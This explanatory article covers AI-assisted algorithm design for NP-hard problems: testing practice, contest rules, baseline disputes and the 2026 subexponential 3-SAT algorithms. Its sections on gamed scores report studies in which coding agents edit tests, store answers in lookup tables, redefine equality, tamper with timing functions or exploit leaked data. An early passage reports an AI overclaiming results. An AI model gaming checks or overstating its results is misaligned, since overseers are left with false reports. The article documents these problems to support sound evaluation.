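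Claude wrote the code and ran the experiments. GPT-5.5 read the literature and proposed directions in a separate conversation, including the idea of searching several bases. A researcher passed messages between them and set standards for evidence. After a few early comparisons, Claude recommended abandoning the search over several bases, and it continued only after further exchanges with GPT-5.5. In a related project on independent sets, Claude claimed that some new graphs were hard for existing solvers, then withdrew several of the claims after repeated tests. Some early experiments had run 24 solvers on 16 processor cores, which made the solvers look slower than they were.

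The researcher did more than relay text or check progress in 156 messages. Of these, 49 concerned evidence and fair testing, and only 6 mainly proposed a method or design constraint. Message counts are a crude measure, and there was no comparison with an agent working alone. But the episodes suggest that the worker agent could carry out a difficult experiment and still draw too broad a conclusion from it, a weakness that benchmark scores can hide.

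### Contests

Contests test programs under rules that their developers did not write. ALE-Bench (2025) uses 40 past tasks from the heuristic contests of AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, and compares AI systems with the human contestants. Lv and colleagues note that its experiments generally allow up to four hours of development, but only two to ten seconds for most program runs. With such short runs, success depends on finding a good solution quickly, and may not carry over to a solver that must keep improving a tour for an hour.

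The SAT Competition added an AI track in 2026, in which a solver tuned by AI could win only if it beat the best solver developed without AI. 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026) reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the category for parallel solvers on satisfiable formulas. The team had AI agents rewrite parts of an entire solver and test the changes on a computing cluster. The article is promotional, and its claim of stable gains on all kinds of unseen data goes well beyond what one category can show. The win is still meaningful because the solver had to beat a strong human-designed rival, not just its own starting version.

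*The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader contest that begins on 4 January 2027. Teams will build systems that write algorithms for 60 of the benchmark's problems, released 15 a week. In the main track, the organisers will run the programs on hidden instances, using two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, with time limits of ten seconds to five minutes. Gurobi and other commercial solvers are not allowed in this track, so the scores will not be directly comparable with the 39% from the benchmark. The finalists will face problems in February that are not in the published benchmark, and will have to submit both their algorithms and the code of the systems that wrote them.

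## Testing a program: counterexamples, fair comparisons and gamed scores

A checker can confirm a single solution, but people use a program on new instances. Testing can prove that a program is faulty and estimate how well it does on a certain kind of instance, but it cannot prove that the program works on every instance.

### A greedy rule that fails

Suppose a model writes this program for minimum vertex cover and claims that it always finds the smallest cover:

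```
def greedy(vertices, edges):
    cover, left = set(), list(edges)
    while left:
        v = max(vertices, key=lambda x: sum(x in e for e in left))
        cover.add(v)
        left = [e for e in left if v not in e]
    return cover
```

The program repeatedly takes the vertex with the most uncovered edges. The rule sounds sensible, and a feasibility checker will accept every cover it returns. To test whether the covers are also minimal, a user can compare them with the results of brute force:

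```
from itertools import combinations

def brute_force(vertices, edges):
    for k in range(len(vertices) + 1):
        for cover in combinations(vertices, k):
            if all(u in cover or v in cover for u, v in edges):
                return set(cover)
```

The seven-vertex example graph has 2^7 = 128 vertex subsets. Brute force tries them in order of size, rejects all 29 subsets with fewer than three vertices, and finds {a1, a2, a3}. The greedy program follows the same rule as the starting heuristic in the previous section. It takes c first and ends with four vertices, so this graph is a counterexample to the claim.

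Software engineers call this method differential testing. They run two programs on the same inputs and look for disagreements. The tester doesn't have to think of a counterexample, because a computer can try every small graph. There are only 1,024 graphs on five numbered vertices and 32,768 on six. Five vertices are enough to show that the greedy rule can fail. On the path v1–v2–v3–v4–v5, the smallest cover is {v2, v4}. The three middle vertices tie with two edges each, and if the program starts with v3, its cover has three vertices.

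Python's `max` picks whichever tied vertex comes first in the list, so the program may pass on one numbering of the path and fail on another. Tests should therefore shuffle the vertices. Shuffling also works as a test on graphs too large for brute force, because an exact program must return a cover of the same size after any shuffle. If the sizes differ, the larger cover is not optimal. If the program returns a valid cover smaller than the brute-force one, the brute-force program has a bug.

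### Guarantees and performance

The approximation algorithm from the first section, which takes both ends of any uncovered edge, is proven to return a cover at most twice the minimum size. The greedy program has no such guarantee, but on the example graph it returns four vertices, while the approximation algorithm returns six, whichever edges it picks.

On other graphs, the greedy program does much worse. One such graph has 100 vertices on the left. For each i from 2 to 100, it has as many vertices on the right as possible, each joined to i left-hand vertices, with no left-hand vertex used twice for the same i. This gives 382 right-hand vertices. The 100 on the left cover every edge, but the greedy program takes all 382 on the right. It starts there because one right-hand vertex has 100 edges, while each left-hand vertex has at most 99. At every later step, a right-hand vertex still has the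 most uncovered edges.

| Graph | Smallest cover | Greedy program | Both ends of each picked edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-vertex example | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 482-vertex construction | at most 100 | 382 | at most 200 |

Larger versions of this construction push the greedy program's ratio up without limit, although slowly. A user whose graphs resemble the first one may still reasonably prefer the greedy program, but the guarantee also covers graphs the user hasn't tested. Running both methods and keeping the smaller cover gives four vertices on the example and at most twice the minimum on any graph.

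### Larger instances with known answers

Brute force soon becomes too slow as instances grow, but a tester can still know the optimum of a large instance by choosing the solution first, called a planted solution, and building the instance around it. For vertex cover, the tester can divide 3,000 vertices into 1,000 triangles and choose one vertex in each triangle to leave out of the cover. The tester then adds more edges at random, but never between two left-out vertices, and shuffles the vertex numbers to hide the choice. The other 2,000 vertices cover every edge, and no smaller cover exists because each triangle needs at least two.

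Planted instances can be easier than they look. In this construction, the left-out vertices tend to have fewer edges, so a greedy rule may find the planted cover just by picking the vertices with the most edges. The tester should run a simple method on the same instances. If that method also finds the planted solution every time, the instances are too easy for the test to distinguish good programs from weak ones.

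Another way to get hard instances is to filter random ones. For the FrontierOR Challenge, Wang and colleagues generate instances, measure their difficulty with Gurobi, and continue until the set is as hard as they want. Instances chosen this way are hard for Gurobi, but a specialised method may solve them easily.

### Measuring how running time grows

A tester can measure how the running time grows by doubling the instance size n several times and timing the program at each size. If the time is proportional to n^k, each doubling multiplies it by 2^k, so a factor of about four suggests quadratic growth.

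A good fit doesn't prove that the running time is polynomial. Suppose a program takes n² + 2^(n/100) steps:

| n | n² | 2^(n/100) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250,000 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 |
| 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 4,000 | 16,000,000 | about 1.1 trillion |

A tester who stops at n = 1,000 will measure almost perfectly quadratic growth. Tests at larger sizes would reveal this program's faster growth, but they could not rule out another term that dominates only at still larger sizes. Worst-case time is also the maximum over all instances of a given size, and tests sample only some of them.

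Time limits can distort the curve too. If the tester drops the runs that time out, the slow instances disappear from the larger sizes, and running time seems to grow more slowly than it does. The report should give the share of unfinished runs at each size.

### Held-out instances, baselines and repeated runs

A program may do well only on instances that resemble those used in its design. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the FrontierCO study, criticises earlier tests of machine-learning methods for mostly using randomly generated instances of the same kind as the training data. These were often graphs with fewer than a thousand vertices. The best human-designed solvers came close to the optimum on them within seconds, which left little room to show an improvement. Random instances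 can also change with the random seed or the version of Python, so two papers may describe the same test but use different data.

Feng and colleagues took their test instances from public libraries, contests and research papers instead. They chose the harder ones partly for their structure, such as independent-set problems derived from logical formulas. But a language model may have read about public instances during training, or even seen their best known solutions. A company can avoid this by testing on its own recent orders.

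The held-out instances must also stay separate from the development set. Once a team changes a program in response to a held-out result, the instances that produced that result have become development instances. Lv and colleagues removed some travelling salesman instances from their reported comparison because these had also been in the development set, and they did not use the held-out results for further tuning.

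An existing method used as a baseline should get the same machine, time limit and tuning effort as the new program. In the case described in the last section, changing one setting in the existing travelling salesman solver matched everything four coding agents had achieved.

Each program should also get the same number of attempts. If a randomised program finds the optimum in 10% of its runs, the best of 20 runs will reach the optimum about 88% of the time. Comparing that best result with a single run of the baseline would make two identical programs look very different. A report should state how many runs each program had and how widely the results varied.

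Wins on a few instances can also be luck. If two programs are equally good and never tie, one of them will win on at least eight of ten instances about once in nine comparisons. An evolutionary search makes a lucky win more likely because it tries many candidates. Suppose 20 candidates are exactly as good as the baseline and their results are independent. The chance that at least one beats the baseline on eight or more of ten instances is about two in three. The search would keep that candidate, and its advantage would disappear on new instances.

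### Neural networks against a greedy algorithm

A dispute about independent sets that began in 2022 shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. The vertices left out of a cover form an independent set, so finding the largest independent set is the same task as finding the smallest cover. In the example graph, the largest independent set is {c, b1, b2, b3}.

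Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber of Amazon published a method that used a graph neural network, which calculates a number for each vertex by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. They reported that it matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of variables. But for independent set, they compared it with only one older approximation algorithm, whose running time on graphs with n vertices grew roughly as n^2.9, for n up to 500.

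*Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compared the neural network with a much simpler algorithm, which repeatedly adds the vertex with the fewest remaining edges to its set, then deletes that vertex and its neighbours. Both this paper and the original used random graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. With five edges per vertex, the greedy algorithm's sets were 6% larger than the neural network's. On graphs with a million vertices, the greedy algorithm was more than 10,000 times faster. That factor is rough, because the neural network's times came from a chart in the original paper and the greedy algorithm ran on a laptop, but different hardware could hardly explain such a large difference. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued that nobody should take a new method seriously unless it at least beats this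 algorithm.

In their reply to the two critics, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) switched to another type of neural network and raised the penalty for choosing neighbouring vertices. With three edges per vertex, the sets reached 94.7% of a known upper bound, about level with the greedy algorithm. With five, a small gap remained. They also replaced the quadratic-time check for neighbouring vertices in the network's output with one that went through the list of edges once. The total running time then grew as about n^0.8, compared with the n^1.15 that the critics had measured for the greedy algorithm.

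These exponents describe only the sizes tested. Growth of n^0.8 cannot continue forever, because reading n vertices takes time proportional to n. A smaller exponent may also matter little in practice. Suppose one program is 100 times slower than another at a million vertices. If the slower program's time grew as n^0.8 and the faster program's as n^1.15, the slower one would catch up at about 500 billion vertices.

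Schuetz and colleagues also objected that sparse random graphs favour greedy algorithms and differ from real networks, which often have a few heavily connected hubs. They pointed to results suggesting that their approach did better on dense graphs. This is a fair objection to drawing general conclusions about neural networks, but their own independent-set results came from sparse random graphs. Matching the greedy algorithm was also a modest achievement. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi report that on graphs with three edges per vertex, simulated annealing reaches 98.4% of the same upper bound and the true optimum is probably about 99.0%. They proposed testing on graphs with more than 16 edges per vertex, where they expected the problem to become much harder.

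A similar argument concerned maximum cut, which asks for a division of the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) responded to the critic Stefan Boettcher in a second *Reply to* paper. They reported that the new network improved their cuts by about 4.5%, enough to beat Boettcher's greedy baseline. Boettcher then extended the greedy search, and it beat the network by about 2%.

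Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested newer methods for independent set on both sparse and dense graphs. KaMIS, a human-designed solver, ran on one processor thread for up to 24 hours. The AI methods had powerful graphics processors for up to 96 hours, including any training. The greedy algorithm and the trained methods each got the best of 20 attempts. The table gives the average size of the sets found in eight random graphs with 3,000 vertices, for a selection of the methods:

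| Method | 10 edges per vertex | 30 edges per vertex | 100 edges per vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS | 954.3 | 493.1 | 201.5 |
| iSCO (sampling, no training) | 950.9 | 491.6 | 200.4 |
| LwD (reinforcement learning) | 934.1 | 473.3 | 190.8 |
| Greedy algorithm | 907.1 | 451.9 | 183.6 |
| DIFUSCO (diffusion model) | 902.0 | 413.4 | 171.4 |
| LTFT (learns which vertex to add next) | 888.3 | 449.0 | 184.0 |

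Density did not help the trained methods. LwD fell short of KaMIS by 2% on the sparsest graphs and 5% on the densest, although its training had stopped early on the densest. Wu and colleagues did not test the original Amazon network, so their results are evidence against the general argument about dense graphs but do not show whether it holds for that method. Most methods, including the greedy algorithm, did about equally well on real-world graphs, probably because those graphs were too easy to reveal differences.

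### Raising the score without solving the problem

The evaluator may be faulty even when the baseline is fair. A search that tries thousands of candidates will keep any that score better because of the evaluator's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search chooses candidates by score.

The simplest cause of a gamed score is an unchecked constraint. Suppose an evaluator for vertex cover checks that x_u + x_v ≥ 1 on every edge and adds up the values, but doesn't check that each value is 0 or 1. On a triangle, a program can return ½ for every vertex and score 1.5, although every real cover has at least two vertices. A score below a proved lower bound means that either the evaluation or the bound is wrong.

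Loose tolerances have a similar effect. In the FrontierOR Challenge, a solution may typically violate a constraint by up to 0.00001. This is harmless for a limit on the number of vans, but if the limit is on a volume measured in millions of litres, the solution can exceed it by ten litres. The checker also rejects a solution if the program's reported objective value differs from the true one by more than a set margin, usually 0.5%. It scores accepted solutions using its own recalculated value, so misreporting within that margin doesn't improve the score.

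Tests can also miss a whole type of input. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler, which translates C programs into machine code, passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. But the suite contained only valid programs, and the compiler also accepted many invalid ones that it should have rejected. Similarly, if every test instance has a valid timetable, a timetabling program could pass without being able to recognise an instance that has none.

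A program can also store the answers. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to write a C compiler and could see some of the tests. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A vertex cover program could similarly store a good cover for every known test graph, and a feasibility checker would accept these covers because they are valid. A tester could expose a simple table by shuffling the vertex numbers, or a more elaborate one by running the program on new graphs.

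Less blatantly, a program may store no answers but have settings that suit the development instances and few others. In an earlier study, which *SpecBench* includes as an appendix, three models from 2025 spent 100 steps improving programs for ten heuristic contest problems from ALE-Bench. In 46.8% of cases, the program improved on the visible instances but not on the full hidden set. The study labels all of these cases reward hacking, but most could be ordinary overfitting. Asking the models to review their own progress for signs of gaming did not reliably help. When they reviewed it after every improvement in the visible score, the rate was 64.8%, compared with 44.1% without review.

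### How often agents game their scores

Other measurements show that coding agents often exploit a faulty test when they have the chance. Most of these measurements come from general programming and machine learning, so they don't show how often this happens on NP-hard problems.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. Models were told to follow the instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a suite based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in one based on short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, others wrote code that recognised the exact test input, and a few redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. The paper also cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models such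 as o3 tampered with the function that measured their running time. An agent able to change that function could make a slow routing program look fast.

How much the models cheated depended heavily on their instructions and their access to the tests. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one version of the short problems. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and still let the models use them for feedback, but it did not stop the other forms of cheating.

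Warnings worked less well when the shortcut was in the data. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build programs that predict values in tables. In one task, rows from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so a program could look up the source instead of learning the general pattern. This raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Two AI judges found that, on average, the agents relied on such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. An explicit warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Six of the seven agents had shown awareness of the problem in most of their gamed runs. Delivery data could contain a similar shortcut if the development and test instances came from the same customers on different days.

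Training may contribute to this behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the task 32% to 170% more often than the other.

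Better agent design can reduce gaming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an AI system repeatedly rewrote an agent's design and kept the changes that raised the agent's score. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of gaming fell from 55% for the first design to 32% for a late one, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent. The experiment does not show which changes caused the improvement.

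Instructions alone are unreliable, so the evaluation has to limit what a program can exploit. The FrontierOR Challenge runs each hidden instance separately, without network access, and withholds the logs, objective values and running times, since these could reveal the data. But teams see their score on each hidden instance and can submit once a day during a week-long round, with only the best submission counting. A team could therefore gain a little from luck or from adjusting its programs to those scores. The final round reduces this concern by using new problems.

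The scoring formula can also hide large differences in the costs a program can control. In the challenge, when the goal is to minimise a cost, a program's score is usually the reference cost divided by the program's cost. Suppose the reference plan costs £1,000, of which £900 is fixed. A program that doubles the remaining £100 brings the total to £1,100 but still scores 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that a poor reference solution makes every program look better.

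### A fast check for the search and a slow one for the result

Sometimes the evaluator has to solve an NP-hard problem itself, which makes it too slow for a search with many candidates. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) had AlphaEvolve write a faster evaluator to guide the search, then confirmed the results without using that evaluator.

They wanted to prove limits on approximation algorithms for MAX-k-CUT, the version of maximum cut with k groups. The proofs start from systems of equations known to be hard to approximate and replace each equation with a gadget, a small fixed graph. Some of the gadget's vertices stand for the variables in the equation, and the rest are free. If the variables satisfy the equation, the free vertices can be placed so that a large share of the gadget's edges join different groups; otherwise, every placement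 gives a smaller share. Since a system can have any number of equations, a proof that uses a gadget of fixed size can apply to graphs of every size.

For three groups, a system in which nearly all the equations can hold at once becomes a graph where at least about 57/62 of the edges can join different groups. A system in which only about a third can hold becomes a graph where at most about 55/62 of the edges can. Telling these two kinds of system apart is NP-hard. An algorithm that always achieved more than 55/57 (about 0.9649) of the optimum could tell them apart, so finding such an approximation is also NP-hard.

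To score a gadget with m vertices, a brute-force evaluator tries all k^m ways of dividing the vertices into k groups. The largest gadgets in the final proofs had 14 vertices for three groups (about 4.8 million divisions) and 19 for four (about 275 billion). AlphaEvolve rewrote the evaluator to handle the largest possible m in an average of one second. A faster program might give wrong answers, so the team tested the candidates on graphs from 20 random models and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Each check on its own let some incorrect programs through. After inspecting the programs themselves, the researchers concluded that the two checks together were enough.

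Brute force was too slow to provide correct answers for tests on larger graphs, so the team used answers from earlier evolved programs that had passed. This was a weak point, because an undetected error in one program could have affected the tests for the next. The final evaluators were about 10,000 times faster than brute force on the largest gadgets. For three groups, most of the gain came from more efficient arithmetic. For four, the program used branch and bound to skip many of the possible groupings.

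AlphaEvolve used these evaluators to find a gadget for proving that approximating MAX-4-CUT within a factor of 0.987 is NP-hard. The previous figure was 0.9883, and a lower figure is a stronger result because it rules out more algorithms. For MAX-3-CUT, its figure of 0.9649 improved on earlier gadget proofs, but a different method had already given a stronger result of 16/17, or about 0.941. The team then checked the final gadgets with a program that tried every case, so an error in a fast evaluator could not have made these theorems false, though it could have made the search miss a better gadget.

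## The 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT: a correct theorem that cannot be run

Unlike a test, a theorem about an algorithm's running time covers every instance, but the algorithm may still be useless in practice. The clearest examples are two algorithms for 3-SAT that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found in October 2026. The algorithms refuted one of the most widely used conjectures in complexity theory but offer no advantage on any formula that a computer could store.

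### The hypothesis and its refutation

Trying every assignment for a formula with n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1985, Monien and Speckenmeyer lowered this to about 1.618^n (John D. Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Before October 2026, the records were about 1.328^n for deterministic algorithms and 1.307^n, or 2^(0.3865n), for randomized ones (Majdoddin, 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*).

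Each of these results lowered the base, the number raised to the power n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If ETH is true, the base cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. A subexponential algorithm, which runs in time 2^(o(n)), would refute ETH because its exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

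OpenAI announced such an algorithm on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Both are deterministic, and both run in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

They also count the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. The best earlier counting algorithm took about 1.637^n steps.

Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) gives 17 October as the original date of OpenAI's preprint, so the two results came at almost the same time. Anthropic describes them as independent.

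Both proofs have versions in Lean. A much simpler refutation followed a month later, as John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### Turning a formula into a network

Anthropic's algorithm first rewrites the counting problem as a sum. The formula from the first section is small enough to show how:

1. P or Q or R
2. not P or Q or not R
3. P or not Q or S
4. not P or not R or not S

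Each clause gets its own copy of each variable it contains. That makes 12 copies, which can be set in 2^12 = 4,096 ways. An equality test between each pair of successive copies of the same variable has the value 1 if the two copies agree and 0 if they don't. P appears in all four clauses and needs three tests, Q and R need two each, and S needs one, for a total of eight.

For each setting of the copies, we multiply the eight tests by four more values, one per clause, which are 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The product is 1 if all the copies agree and all the clauses hold, and 0 otherwise, so the products for all 4,096 settings add up to the number of satisfying assignments, which is 9.

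So far this is a step backwards, since the original formula has only 16 assignments to try. The advantage is that every connection between clauses is now an equality test, which the algorithm can rewrite.

For a large formula, the algorithm sorts the clauses into groups and treats each group as a node of a complete graph, in which an edge joins every pair of nodes. The edge between two nodes carries a string of bits for the variables tested between them. Each node has a table that gives a value for every setting of the strings on its edges. The algorithm balances the groups so that all the strings have about the same length. Majdoddin calls the resulting sum the clique sum:

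```
sum over all edge strings of the product of all node tables
```

If the edges carry S bits altogether, trying every combination takes 2^S steps.

### Why one order of merging is not enough

The usual shortcut is to merge nodes until one number is left. To merge two nodes, a program adds up the products of their table entries over every value of the string between them. The merged node gets a table indexed by the strings on its remaining edges.

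The difficulty is the size of the tables. In any merging order, some merged node must contain between a third and two thirds of the K original nodes, so at least K/3 × 2K/3 = 2K²/9 edges lead out of it. The whole graph has about K²/2 edges, so the table must cover at least about four ninths of all the bits and has at least about 2^(4S/9) entries. A single order of merging can therefore reduce the exponent by a constant factor, but it cannot make the ratio of the exponent to S approach zero.

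Anthropic's algorithm avoids this limit by splitting the sum into many parts and merging different parts in different orders.

### Rewriting the crossings

The algorithm arranges the nodes in a square grid. Any two rows and two columns meet in four nodes:

```
a ----- a'
|  \ /  |
|  / \  |
b ----- b'
```

It can merge all the nodes in each row, which removes the edges within rows, or all the nodes in each column, which removes the edges within columns. Both options leave the diagonals a–b' and a'–b in place. In a large grid almost every edge is a diagonal of some rectangle, so the diagonals account for nearly all the cost.

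The central trick is easiest to see when each diagonal carries a single bit. Let x and v be the copies of one bit at a and b', and let y and u be the copies of the other bit at a' and b. The two tests require x = v and y = u. If the algorithm merges rows, the top row holds x and y, the bottom row holds u and v, and the merged tables must share two bits to make the comparison.

Write [x = v] for the value of a test. The product of the two tests satisfies

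2 [x = v] [y = u] = R + C,

where R and C are both 0 if an odd number of the four bits are 1. Otherwise

R = σ(x, y) σ(v, u) and C = σ(x, u) σ(v, y),

where σ is −1 if both of its arguments are 1, and +1 if they aren't. Some examples:

| x, y, u, v | Do both tests hold? | R | C | R + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | No | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | No | +1 | −1 | 0 |
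| 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the algorithm merges rows, R needs one shared bit instead of two. The sign σ(x, y) depends only on the top row, and σ(v, u) only on the bottom row, so the algorithm only has to check across the rows whether x and y differ exactly when u and v do. Similarly, C needs one shared bit for columns. R may still need two bits for columns, and C two for rows. For either term, the row and column bits add up to three, compared with four for the original tests. Neither term is correct alone, but their errors cancel because they have opposite signs.

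Expanding every bit separately would produce far too many terms. Anthropic's paper applies the identity to blocks of three bits, with signs from the multiplication table of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. It then collects similar terms into a manageable number of pieces. The paper also gives a more efficient set of pieces, which reduces the combined row and column cost to about 1/√2 (71%) of the original.

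The algorithm tries every way of choosing one piece for each rectangle in the grid. For each combination, it compares the total cost of merging rows with that of merging columns, then merges in the direction with the smaller total. The two totals add up to at most about 71% of the original sum, so the smaller one is at most about 71% of the original cost of merging in one direction.

### Repeating the step

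Merging turns a grid of g × g nodes into g nodes. The algorithm sorts these into somewhat fewer, larger groups, which form a new complete graph, and applies the same step to that graph. It stops when the graph is small enough to try every combination of strings, which in Anthropic's paper means 2^18, or 262,144, nodes.

Each additional round needs a starting graph with more than the square of the previous number of nodes. The exponents below follow from the paper's parameters, as Majdoddin sets them out:

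| Rounds | Nodes in the starting graph | Exponent as a share of S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^18 | 1 |
| 1 | 2^72 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2^186 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2^420 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2^894 | 0.32 |

The first few rounds save less than 29% each because balancing the groups offsets part of the saving. Later, every two rounds roughly halve the exponent and roughly quadruple the logarithm of the number of nodes. The exponent's share of S is therefore proportional to 1/√log K, which explains the square root in the running time.

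The algorithm first splits a formula with many clauses per variable into sparser formulas, whose number grows only subexponentially. It then counts the solutions of each using a network with variables at its nodes. Extra parity checks cancel the contributions of assignments that violate many clauses. The factor log log n comes from the number of clauses per variable that remains after the splitting.

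OpenAI's main algorithm reaches a similar bound without this tower of graphs. It uses interpolation, which takes several values that are easier to compute and recovers from them a quantity that is hard to compute directly.

### What the bound means at particular sizes

The O in the running time hides a constant factor. The same is true of OpenAI's new bound for multiplying integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, another asymptotic gain, which Harvey (2026) discusses in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. For 3-SAT, suppose that the hidden constant is 1 and that logarithms are to base 2. The running time is then 2^(fn), with f = log log n / √log n:

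| Variables | f | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 1 | The same as trying every assignment |
| 2^64 | 0.75 | Slower than the 1985 algorithm |
| 2^256 | 0.5 | Slower than 1.307^n |
| about 2^560 | 0.386 | Level with 1.307^n |

Between 16 and 65,536 variables, f is above 1, so the bound is worse than the bound for trying every assignment. At 1,000 variables it is about 2^1,051 steps, compared with 2^1,000. Storing one bit for each of 2^64 variables would take more than two million terabytes. The new bound matches the old record at 2^560 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

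No one could finish a worst-case run at these sizes either. A billion computers, each taking a billion steps a second since the Big Bang, would have completed fewer than 2^120 steps by now. At 65,536 variables the bound is 2^65,536. A new algorithm would make a practical difference in the worst case only if it began to outperform existing ones at a few hundred variables or fewer. Established solvers handle much larger formulas only by exploiting the formulas' structure.

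### The real crossover points

The hidden constants are much larger than 1. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithms stop trying every assignment. The main algorithm stops only at about 2^(10^10) variables. A second algorithm, in an appendix, uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Both algorithms would therefore use brute force on any formula that fits in a computer's memory.

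No one could have found this theorem by benchmarking, and benchmarks cannot test it, because OpenAI's algorithm would look like the most naive method available on every formula in the SAT Competition.

Majdoddin calculated crossover points for Anthropic's algorithm, the input sizes from which its proved running time beats that of the best earlier methods. He then improved the construction to bring them down:

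| Type of formula | As published | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| One clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses | about 2^420 clauses |
| 4.26 clauses per variable | 2^552,042 clauses | 2^10,766 clauses |
| Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

The first two rows compare the algorithm with earlier counting methods, and the third compares it with the best deterministic method for deciding satisfiability. All the figures use only the leading term of the running time, so the true crossover points are at least this high. Majdoddin proves the improved figures in the first two rows, but the one in the last row is an estimate. Writing 2^(8.6 × 10^9) in binary would take about a gigabyte, even before listing any variables.

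The table of rounds shows why the numbers are so large. Anthropic's bound allows for three edge bits per clause. If a formula has as many clauses as variables, S can therefore be up to 3n, and the exponent must be below a third of S to beat 2^n. Four rounds bring it down to 0.32 S, but they need a graph with 2^894 nodes. In the paper's construction, the number of clauses must be at least the ninth power of the number of nodes, which is 2^8,046. This agrees with the paper's remark that the bound beats trying every assignment only if the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000. Beating the best earlier algorithms takes more rounds.

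One of Majdoddin's improvements is to count the edge bits exactly. A formula with m clauses and n variables needs 3m − n equality tests if every variable occurs in it. The four-clause example needs 12 − 4 = 8, whereas Anthropic's bound is 12. He also uses smaller groups, replaces brute force on the final graph with ordinary merging, and distributes the clauses more evenly. With this distribution, the number of clauses only needs to be somewhat larger than the square of the number of nodes.

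Majdoddin wrote his paper with Claude models, which searched for proofs, ran calculations and drafted text under his direction. Independent calculations support the paper's mathematical model. Tulsyan, in a separate note, also calculated 2^33,858 for the published algorithm, and Majdoddin's model reproduces Szeider's figure of 2^275,616 for formulas with five clauses per variable, measured against exhaustive search.

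The crossover point is much higher for general formulas because the parity checks add many shared bits. Even with careful counting, there are about 2,500 per variable, compared with four for a formula with one clause per variable (both figures count each bit twice, once at each end of its edge). The share of S must therefore fall much further, which takes about 25 rounds.

Better constants would not solve this problem. Majdoddin proved that algorithms which rewrite and merge a grid in this way have an exponent of at least about S/log K on a graph with K nodes. For general 3-SAT, the exponent would have to fall to a few ten-thousandths of S, so log K would have to be in the thousands. He therefore calculates that no algorithm of this kind can gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, however efficient its pieces are. The limit does not apply to other kinds of algorithm, including OpenAI's.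 Extending Anthropic's method to escape the limit would require pieces that connect three or more merged groups at once. Nobody has constructed such pieces, and Majdoddin argues that even they might not be enough.

### Which other problems become easier

A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't imply one for every problem in NP. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, every problem in NP can be translated into it, but the translation can increase the number of variables.

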